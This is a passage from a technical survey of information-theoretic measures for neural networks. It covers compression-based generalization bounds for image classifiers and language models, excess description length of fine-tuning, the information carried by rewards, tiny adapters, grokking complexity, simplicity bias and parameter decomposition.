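The divergence is smaller when many networks work equally well. Suppose 2^30,000 networks do, and each has a code of 100,000 bits. Sending one of them at random takes only about 70,000 bits, which lowers the gap from 0.19 to 0.16. The volume-based code described earlier saves bits in the same way, with Q equal to P restricted to the low-loss region. The guarantee then applies to the average over random draws from Q, so a particular network in the region could do worse.

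### Bounds for image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network, in 2017. It limited the error to 16.1% on a two-class version of the MNIST digits. Dziugaite and Roy got this bound by retraining the network specifically to make it small.

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) looked for properties of ordinary training that make networks compressible. They injected noise into one layer of an image classifier and found that it faded as it passed through the later layers, so a layer's weights don't have to be exact. They therefore described each weight matrix by a shorter list of numbers. To get each number, they flipped the signs of some of the matrix's entries according to a random pattern, then added up all the entries. Sender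 and receiver agree on the patterns in advance, so only the list counts toward the code. By their formula, one layer with 2.36 million weights needed only about 23,000 numbers, but one of the early layers needed almost six times as many numbers as it has weights. These counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show which layers compress well but don't give a usable limit on the error.

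As they acknowledge, their theorem is also limited to the compressed network and doesn't cover the original. The two networks agree closely on the training images, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they agree on new ones. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later developed a framework that extends these bounds to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used existing compression tools instead. They pruned two thirds of the weights of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and quantized the rest, which left 452 KiB. The network still worked when they added random noise to the remaining weights, so PAC-Bayes let them subtract 102 KiB, leaving 350 KiB, or about 2.4 bits per training image. With a training error of 35%, the simple formula would put the limit on the error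 for new images well above 100%. Olivier Catoni's sharper form of PAC-Bayes gave a limit of 96.5%, compared with the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues shortened the codes by training each network in a random subspace, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments described earlier. They also trained the allowed values of the coordinates along with the coordinates. For MNIST, this cut the code from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB.

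| Dataset | Limit on error, pruning and quantization | Limit on error, subspace code | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 | 100% | 58.2% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 99.9% |

Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and counting only the code for the fine-tuning, lowered the CIFAR10 limit to 35.1%.

### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. The tokens in a text depend on each other. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

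In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples that the guarantee requires. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all V tokens in the vocabulary. If the uniform part has a weight of α, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss per token is at most log₂(V/α) bits. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and α = 0.1, that is about 19 bits.

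A dataset contains far fewer documents than tokens, so the code had to be extremely short. The researchers trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from scratch, using LoRA matrices restricted to a random subspace. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits per token, but its bound was 70.76 bits per token.

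In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived a bound that counts tokens instead of documents as examples. It uses a variant of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With billions or trillions of tokens, ordinary quantization compresses the weights enough for the bound to be informative.

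| Model and code | Unit | Limit, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subspace code | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, quantized | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Larger LLaMA models predict the text better, but the largest of the three has the worst limit because its code is ten times as long as the smallest model's.

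The improvement comes with a weaker guarantee. The token-level bound keeps every context from the training data fixed and limits the average loss over new draws of the next token, so it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues defend this quantity by noting that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model can't do well by remembering which one came next. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. But that correlation covers only a handful of models from one family, which all improve with size on almost any measure. Their comparison with a Markov chain, which predicts each token from the few before it, is more convincing. The best bound they could get for the Markov chain was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2.

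### Why larger models can have tighter bounds

Developers usually increase the amount of data along with the model, so a growing code need not loosen the bound. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied the compute-optimal case, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their bound depends on C, the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The gap is at most

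C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization loss

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around what the model itself expects. The earlier token-level bound multiplied the largest possible loss by √(C/2). Here the square root of C appears only alongside smaller factors, and ln V is multiplied by C itself.

The paper's worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, so C is about 1/9. The first term is then about 1.2 nats, whereas the earlier formula would give at least 2.6. The term √(2C), which comes from mixing in the uniform distribution, adds about 0.5, and the other two terms add little. The total is about 1.8 nats per token, so with a training loss of around 2, the bound on the loss for redrawn tokens is nearly twice the training loss. This is still far from vacuous, since random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats.

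The researchers evaluated the bound on Pythia models quantized to 4 bits. The bound improved with model size, partly because larger models' loss varied less from token to token and rounding did less damage to them. The two largest terms didn't shrink, because C is fixed when the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed. The researchers suspected that the information in the weights grows more slowly than the number of parameters. They supported this with the prequential estimate, which grew roughly as the square root of model size but isn't the length of an actual code.

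Qiu and colleagues supplied the missing code, the requential code, and put its length into the same bound. At 20 tokens per parameter, C is roughly 0.035 for the requential code, which uses about 1 bit per parameter, and 0.14 for weights stored at 4 bits each. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 0.6 nats for the requential code and 2.0 for the 4-bit code.

For compute-optimal models trained on FineWeb and CIFAR-5M, the requential bound was lower than the bound for an idealized 4-bit code of the same models with no rounding loss. It also tightened as the models grew. On OpenWebText, where each token is one of 96 characters, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters. Random guessing has a loss of about 4.6 nats on this dataset.

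They also varied the size of the model while holding the data fixed at 2 billion tokens. On OpenWebText, the requential bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The 4-bit bound was competitive only for small models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. Earlier compression bounds for image classifiers were tighter for small networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better, and Lotfi and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2022. The requential results suggest that this limitation came from the codes used in the earlier bounds.

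If the number of bits per parameter keeps falling as a power law, the guaranteed gap will approach zero. That is an extrapolation from models with at most a billion parameters. The gap would also shrink more slowly once C is small, because the terms with √C then dominate, and halving them requires cutting C to a quarter.

### Repeating the same data

The bound can also predict overfitting. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens and computed the bound along the way. It was lowest after about one pass and then gradually rose, because the terms that depend on C grew faster than the training loss fell. A bound based on the size of the weight file would not show this, because the file stays the same size however many times training repeats the data.

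Some of this rise is built into the method, because a requential code never gets shorter and the number of different tokens stays at 100 million. The speed of the rise is more informative, since it depends on how far the teacher keeps moving away from the student. An upper limit on the loss can rise while the actual loss on new text is still falling, so the turning point doesn't mean that training should stop after one pass.

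### What the guarantee leaves out

A compression bound limits an average, so it can't exclude rare failures. In the first table, a network with a 100,000-bit code and no training errors could still be wrong on 7% of new inputs. The bound doesn't show which inputs those are, and they could all be of one kind.

The bound also applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. A guarantee for a classifier trained on outdoor photographs does not cover indoor ones. Whenever a language model generates text, its input departs from the training distribution, because each new token follows text that the model produced itself. Finzi and colleagues (2025) suggest that bounding the quality of generated text might be more relevant than bounding prediction loss.

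The guarantee applies only to the network that the code describes, such as the rounded model or the requential student. That network may lack some of the original network's rarer knowledge or behavior.

If the goal is only to know how well a network does on new data from the same source, a test set is much better than a compression bound. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the code length. The main reason to compute compression bounds is therefore to explain why networks generalize, though critics doubt that the bounds explain this.

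### Whether the bounds explain generalization

A bound can be tight without explaining why a network does well on new data. Lotfi and colleagues showed this in 2022 for a popular technique in which researchers train a network on part of the data, use it as the starting point for the code, and count only the bits for later changes. The technique lowered their bound on CIFAR10 error from 58.2% to 16.6%. But the starting network already did well on the remaining images, so encoding the changes could take almost no bits. The bound then amounts to a check on held-out data and doesn't explain the first stage of training, where the learning took place.

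Bounds that count the whole code avoid this problem but leave two gaps. They prove that a network with a short code will generalize, but they don't explain why training finds such networks. Finzi and colleagues concede this about their own argument, which takes the shape of the loss curve as given. A network can also generalize when no one knows a short code for it, as the normally trained GPT-2 model did despite its bound of 70.76 bits. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether any argument from simplicity works for networks with so many parameters.

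Defenders can reply with experiments in which code length changes along with generalization. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels, all of them could lose half their weights without losing accuracy on the training data. Under heavier pruning, the networks with more random labels lost accuracy sooner. In the 2022 experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, fully shuffling the labels raised the error bound to 100% whatever the size of the subspace. Shuffling the pixels of every image removed the advantage of convolutional networks, which rely on neighboring pixels being related, and lengthened their codes. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry had shorter codes and better bounds on rotated digits.

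This reply makes a convincing case that code length depends on the structure a network found in its data, which parameter counts don't measure. The theorem explains why a short enough code rules out pure memorization, but not why gradient descent arrives at networks with short codes when the same architecture can also fit random labels.

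## How much a fine-tuning run writes into a model

Describing a whole network is hard partly because its weights still contain noise from their random starting values. Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, avoids this problem because the receiver already has the starting weights and the sender only has to describe the change.

The prequential protocol can measure how much information fine-tuning adds to a model, with the pretrained model as the shared starting point. It works better than subtracting the old weights from the new ones, which doesn't give a useful measure by itself. Full fine-tuning can change almost every weight a little, so a file of the differences may be as large as the model.

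### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues apply this protocol to n questions whose answers only the sender has. After one pass the receiver has every answer, so further passes add nothing to the message. The finished model still can't predict new answers perfectly, and the bits it needs for them measure what it didn't learn. Subtracting those bits gives the excess description length:

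EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits the i-th answer took before the model trained on it, and L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a fresh answer.

Two related measures subtract something else. Suppose sending 1,000 answers took 900 bits. The finished model needs 0.6 bits per fresh answer but only 0.1 per training answer, because it has memorized some of the training answers. The best possible weights would need 0.5 bits per fresh answer.

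| Measure | What it subtracts from the 900 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus description length | n × the lowest loss any weights could reach on fresh answers | 400 bits |
| Excess description length | n × the finished model's loss on fresh answers | 300 bits |
| Prequential regret | the finished model's total loss on the training answers | 800 bits |

Whitney, Song and colleagues introduced surplus description length in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). Computing it requires a known best loss or a chosen target loss, and enough data to reach that loss. With too little data, it gives only a lower bound. EDL requires only the training log and a test set, so it is practical for small fine-tuning datasets.

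EDL, like the prequential estimate, is a difference between two lengths, though Donoway and colleagues call it a valid description length. They give no procedure for a receiver to rebuild the model from the 300 bits alone.

### What EDL counts

Simple examples, most of them adapted from the same paper, show how far EDL can differ from the amount of information in the weights.

For the million random image labels from the first section, the message takes about 10 million bits, or 10 per label. If the finished model is suitably unsure about new images, each of their labels also takes 10 bits, so the EDL is zero even though the weights contain all the memorized labels.

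EDL can also be negative. Suppose the finished model is overconfident: for each new image, it gives one label a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. A fresh label then takes about 16.6 bits to encode on average, and the EDL is about −6.6 million bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL can't be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on fresh data. Too high a learning rate or too many passes over the same data can violate this condition. A single measurement can also fall slightly below zero by chance, especially with a small test set.

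One example can remove many bits of uncertainty. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a particular question. If the answer is yes, the learner has found the rule, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty. The learner gave "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so sending that answer also takes 10 bits. A "yes" is rare, however, so the question yields only about 0.01 bits on average. The paper states that such an example adds at most log₂ k bits to the EDL, where k is the number of possible answers, but this limit, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, holds only on average. A written demonstration has many more possible values than a yes or no, so it can easily carry 10 bits.

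Structure that applies only to rare inputs adds little to the EDL. Learning a rule that saves 8 bits on one input in 10,000 lowers the average loss by 0.0008 bits. Among 100,000 training examples, about 10 involve the rule, and if the model learns it after the first five, the rule adds about 40 bits to the EDL. A behavior that appears only after a rare phrase would add just as little.

A task made up of many separate facts gives a less obvious result. Suppose there are 1,000 arbitrary facts of 8 bits each, every example tests one of them at random, and the model remembers a fact after seeing it once. The paper's formula gives these values:

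| Training examples | Facts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 37 | 0.4 |
| 1,790 | 833 | 4,270 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.8 |

After 100 examples, the model has stored about 760 bits of facts, but the EDL is only 37 bits. The model still fails on most new questions, so the subtraction removes about 7.2 bits per example. EDL therefore greatly understates what the weights contain until the model has seen a large share of the facts.

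Learning the answer format has the opposite effect on the start of the curve. If an unfamiliar format adds 20 bits to each of the first 10 answers and nothing afterwards, the EDL is 200 bits after 10 examples, or 20 per example. After 1,000 examples, the format accounts for 0.2 bits per example. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of each answer that shows the ability in question.

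### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that a model already has but doesn't show, or teach it one it lacks. Testing the model before fine-tuning may not distinguish these cases, because it scores badly in both. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or money may be able to elicit a dangerous ability, while teaching one takes more of both.

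Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, because a few examples are enough to show the model what to do. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, they expect EDL per example to rise first, as in the table of facts, and fall only later.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests this on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough. In the most convincing experiment, which Donoway and colleagues preview in their paper, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then began to look like eliciting, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

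The curves alone are less reliable, because learning a new format also makes EDL per example fall at first. A teaching run that stops early could look like an eliciting run.

The same experiments tested when a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, does worse than training the whole model. Adapters fell behind above about 1 bit of EDL per trainable parameter for teaching, but at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting. Tan and colleagues measured that adapters can hold a couple of bits per parameter, so a lack of storage space can't easily explain the lower figure. A small adapter may have room for the information but be unable to make the particular change that the task needs.

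Another approach is to find how few parameters can be trained while still getting much of the gain from fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. A random seed can specify which parameters were trained, so only their values need to be stored. At 16 bits each, 100 values take 200 bytes.

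*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. The program can be of any kind and might contain compressed training examples, an adapter or a prompt. Its length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

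The experiments covered mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks, but getting the best scores from models that had only been pretrained typically required megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Post-training had evidently put useful information into the weights, but the amount is uncertain because the measured lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest program possible. A better search might find a much shorter program for the pretrained model.

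### How much a reward can carry

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and is trained on their scores. One answer with its score is called an episode. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that with the usual methods, called policy gradients, the model learns only about 1 bit per episode.

Each reinforcement learning update is a direction in weight space multiplied by a number. Moving in that direction makes the answer the model just gave more likely, and computing it doesn't require the score. The number reflects how much better the answer scored than average. Since only the number depends on the score, an update can't contain more information about what scores well than the number does. With a right-or-wrong score, the limit per update is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and zero if it never succeeds.

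Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt provides at most one bit, so the whole run provides at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and it matched full fine-tuning. Supervised training may provide about one bit per token, so a single answer can provide thousands of bits.

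The argument also gives a code for the final weights. If sender and receiver share the starting model, the problems, the training program and a random seed, the receiver can generate every attempt itself, so the sender transmits only the scores. These take at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kB, and let the receiver reproduce the exact final weights, even after full fine-tuning, provided that both computers' arithmetic agrees. The code might be shorter, because all 32 scores for a problem depend on one correct answer. If an answer takes 15 bits, the sender can transmit the answer key in 150,000 bits.

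The 1-bit limit comes from how developers score the attempts. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, points out that scoring every token could provide information in proportion to the answer's length. Thinking Machines note that an algorithm that learns to predict its surroundings could extract much more information from each episode.

Rewards are a poor way to teach arbitrary facts because each episode provides little information. If a secret is one of 100 equally likely codes, a demonstration supplies all 6.6 bits at once, but a wrong guess rules out only one code. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, another blog post, describes a small memorization test in which the number of episodes needed grew almost in proportion to the number of options. This fits the earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning stored none of the planted two-digit codes.

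### Thirteen parameters

Other experiments have found that small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. An early example is *Tina* (2025), which used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) puts the cost at about $9. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model could match the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on two math benchmarks.

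Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, the P matrices are random and fixed, and the v's are the only trained numbers. Many matrices share the same v's. A receiver who has the model can compute U, Σ and V, and a seed supplies the P's, so the sender only has to transmit the v's.

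Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. The training run had about 90,000 episodes and could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers can hold only 208 bits.

The jump on GSM8K probably overstates how much the model learned. In a second set of results, the same model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 parameters. The untrained score there comes from another group's study, so differences in prompts or scoring may explain much of the discrepancy, and some of the original 15-point gain may reflect a better answer format. Harder problems give better evidence. This table shows the average over six math benchmarks, including GSM8K, after training on more difficult material:

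| Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training just thirteen parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included problems similar to those in the tests. All the tests were in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions.

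Supervised training did much worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the many details in a written solution that are irrelevant to solving the problem, all of which the model has to learn under supervised training. A reward carries less information, but all of it is about whether the model succeeded.

A later experiment suggests that the amount of information isn't the main reason. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and an ordinary adapter. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token. This signal carries far more information than one score per answer, yet on math problems it led to rewards about 10% higher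 than training the tiny adapter on rewards directly. The main reason seems to be that the model trains on text it would plausibly write itself, so it doesn't have to learn a different style.

The resulting adapters kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance across four kinds of task and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Once compressed, they were small enough to give informative generalization bounds.

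### What a short update implies

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised training and reinforcement learning may each teach a model new abilities or only elicit existing ones. Good demonstrations can give a model behavior it would not have produced on its own, but other supervised training may only bring out what is already there. For reinforcement learning, the result depends partly on how tightly the training keeps the model near its starting point.

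A short code shows that the original weights already held what the tuned model uses only if the code is also quick to decode. The 40 kB code made of scores requires the receiver to repeat the whole training run, and that computation could create a great deal of structure from very little input, as with AlphaZero. The receiver of the 26-byte adapter only has to add it to the model, so almost everything the tuned model uses on those math problems must already be in the original weights, in a form that a tiny change can reach.

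This holds only for the abilities tested. An adapter that matches full training on math benchmarks may lack other changes that full training made.

The size of an update also depends on the base model. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed finished adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in loss on held-out data. They repeated this for three datasets on seven base models. The same dataset needed quite different file sizes on different models, and even the ranking of the datasets by file size changed.

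The accuracy of the compressed weights also doesn't show how much of the new behavior survives. At about 1 bit per value, one compression method reproduced the weights slightly better than another but kept only 3% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the other kept 86%. The first method had removed rows of the adapter that added little error by its own measure but were important to the model's behavior.

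Few bits can also have large effects. If a model can already answer in two very different ways, a single bit is enough to choose between them. David and colleagues came close to showing this with an adapter they deliberately trained on bad data, in which each math question had the correct final answer but the reasoning from a different problem. The adapter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%, but heavily compressing it raised accuracy to 82.9%. Much of the damage came from the size of the update. With only the adapter's strongest direction kept, at full precision, the model scored 39.6%. Storing that direction at 1 bit per value raised the score to 81.4%, and changing a single number, the scale of the update, was enough to produce most of this recovery.

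## What the measurements say about learned algorithms

It is hard to tell what a fine-tuning update does from its size, or what a whole network does from its code length. Changes in code length during training can be more informative. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, Branton DeMoss and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the weights falls when the network learns the rule.

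### Complexity before and after grokking

DeMoss and colleagues trained networks on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112. Addition has 12,769 possible problems, and the networks trained on 20% of them. In one example, a small transformer fit its training problems within a few hundred steps but needed about 100,000 to solve the rest.

Compressing the raw weight file with bzip2, a standard compression program, gives a nearly flat line throughout training, because most of the file is noise. The researchers therefore remove as much detail as possible first, much as JPEG compression drops detail that people can't see:

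1. Keep only the strongest directions of each weight matrix, where this saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the loss on the training data has changed by less than a set tolerance.
4. Compress the result with bzip2 and record its size.

An automatic search tries different cutoffs and grid spacings and keeps the smallest file that passes the check. This improved compression by a factor of 30 to 40.

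Measured this way, the networks' complexity rose while they memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization (any pressure toward simpler weights) never generalized, and their complexity stayed high.

The fall in size is evidence that the networks replaced one solution with another, but the compressed networks are still far longer than the rule. A plain list of the training answers for addition takes about 17,400 bits, while a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder needs perhaps a hundred. The simple formula from the section on generalization bounds gives a guarantee about new problems only when the code is shorter than about 7,400 bits. None of the networks compressed well enough for an informative guarantee, even those that had generalized perfectly.

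The tolerance was also generous. The main results allow the loss to change by 1, presumably in nats per problem, while random guessing gives a loss of about 4.7. A compressed network at that limit might give the correct answer a probability of only 37%. However, the rise and fall persisted at other tolerances.

Some of the fall may come from the training method. The researchers' own regularizer favors matrices that concentrate their strength in a few directions, and step 1 exploits that concentration. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay are a fairer test. In these networks, rounding without step 1 missed the rise and fall on addition and subtraction, so a loose upper bound can miss a change that shows up in a tighter one.

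### Memorizing and generalizing at different speeds

Code length alone doesn't explain why a network memorizes first when the general rule is much shorter. Song and Ye propose that the order depends on which solution the network learns faster.

Researchers measured how many passes over the data networks of different sizes needed to generalize on modular division. They also measured how many passes each size needed to memorize random labels with the same information content as the training set. That content is about 43,000 bits for a modulus of 113, which would fill a network with 55,000 parameters at their estimated capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter.

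Memorization time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the labels would fill. The fitted formula gives about 3,100 passes when the labels fill half the capacity, 190 when they fill a quarter and 37 when they fill a tenth. Generalization also speeds up with size, but more steadily, and each doubling of network size cuts the time by slightly more than half. Small networks therefore learn the general rule before they can memorize the answers. Above a certain size, memorization becomes faster than generalization and grokking begins.

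Across ten moduli, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted formulas also implied that no network would grok reliably with a modulus above about 168. The researchers found five exceptions, at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

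The two times aren't fully separate, because a network may do some memorizing while it learns the general rule. The offset also changed with the training settings, so each new setup needs its own calibration. Still, the difference in speed would explain why some networks with room to memorize every answer learned the general rule first.

### When a longer rule gives a shorter code

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Tom Marty and colleagues, treats learning as a choice between two-part codes to explain why networks often rely on shallow cues. Each code contains a rule and the labels encoded using that rule. The bits for the rule are fixed, while the bits for the labels grow with the number of examples, so a short rule that predicts poorly can give the shortest total code on a small dataset, while a longer, more accurate rule gives a shorter one on a large dataset.

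Suppose a network has to sort images into two classes. A rule based on color takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty per label. A rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The shape rule takes 1,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per label, so the rule and labels together take fewer bits with the shape rule once there are more than 1,800 / 0.4 = 4,500 examples.

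A third rule combines shape with a long list of watermarks that reveal where each image came from. It takes 11,000 bits and leaves 0.05 bits per label.

| Examples | Color rule, total bits | Shape rule, total bits | Shape and watermark rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,200 | 11,050 |
| 4,500 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 11,225 |
| 20,000 | 12,200 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 60,000 | 36,200 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
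| 200,000 | 120,200 | 42,000 | 21,000 |

The shape rule is favored only between 4,500 and 60,000 training examples. The third rule may fail on images from a new source if their watermarks are unfamiliar, so more data can make a network less reliable under new conditions. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data sometimes works as regularization.

They tested the theory on colored images of handwritten digits, each with a watermark along one edge. The task was to tell whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. To estimate the bits for each rule, they shuffled all features except the one that rule uses, then computed the prequential estimate for a network trained on the shuffled data. They then trained networks on the original images and recorded the dataset size at which the networks began to rely more on a different feature. Across many versions of the task, the predicted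 and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When there were more watermark patterns, networks needed more data before they switched to watermarks.

This is good evidence that the trade-off predicts which features networks use. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize description length, because the prequential estimate measures how quickly a similar network learns each feature. The result may partly reflect that networks given little data rely on features they can learn from little data. Real networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

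The method also requires the researchers to list the candidate rules in advance. They could do this because they had added the shapes, colors and watermarks to the images themselves. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on ordinary data.

### Equal lengths, different algorithms

We can't tell from the total number of bits which rule a network learned. In the table, the color and shape rules both give 2,900 bits at 4,500 examples, although they use different parts of the image.

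Even the rule's length alone doesn't show which rule it is. In many programming languages, x+x and x*2 both double a number. Each takes three characters, or 24 bits, but the first adds and the second multiplies. The expression x*x is just as long but computes a different function, although it gives the same answers for 0 and 2.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small transformers trained on modular addition can learn at least two different algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle. One adds the angles of the two numbers, while the other averages their positions and works out the answer from where the average falls. A falling complexity curve would fit either algorithm. The researchers had to examine the networks' internals to tell them apart.

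Networks that solve the same problems can also have different code lengths. In the grokking experiments, the code lengths of networks that had all learned the same arithmetic problems varied with the regularizer. A sudden change in a total, such as the drop in the looped model's epiplexity, is therefore a useful sign that something in the network has changed, but finding out what changed requires other methods.

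### Codes made of meaningful parts

A description of a network is more informative if each of its parts does something recognizable. Parameter decomposition looks for such parts in the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components and train them to meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be necessary for any one input, and each should use as few directions and layers as possible. For example, one component might hold the fact that the sky is blue, even if that fact is spread over several layers. Removing the component should then affect only the outputs that depend on the fact.

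The quantity to minimize is the length of a description of which components the network uses on each input and what they contain, rather than the size of the whole weight file.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose correct components they knew. One network passed five input features through a layer with only two dimensions. The method found a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but about 11% too small. Standard matrix factorization could find at most two components, because the matrix has only two independent directions. The test was delicate and worked only after a special adjustment to the method.

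Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so most neurons had to help with several functions. The method still found a component for each function. In a version with the neurons split over two layers, the method found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions together.

Each component in this method is as large as the whole network, so the method takes too much computation to use on language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces, each built from two vectors and confined to one weight matrix. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each input, and training scales the others down by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. A further step is then needed to group the pieces that work together.

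### Decomposing a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They first had to rule out a trivial solution that has a separate component for every training input, each producing the right output for that input alone, plus one leftover component that makes the sum match the weights. Every input would then need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works.

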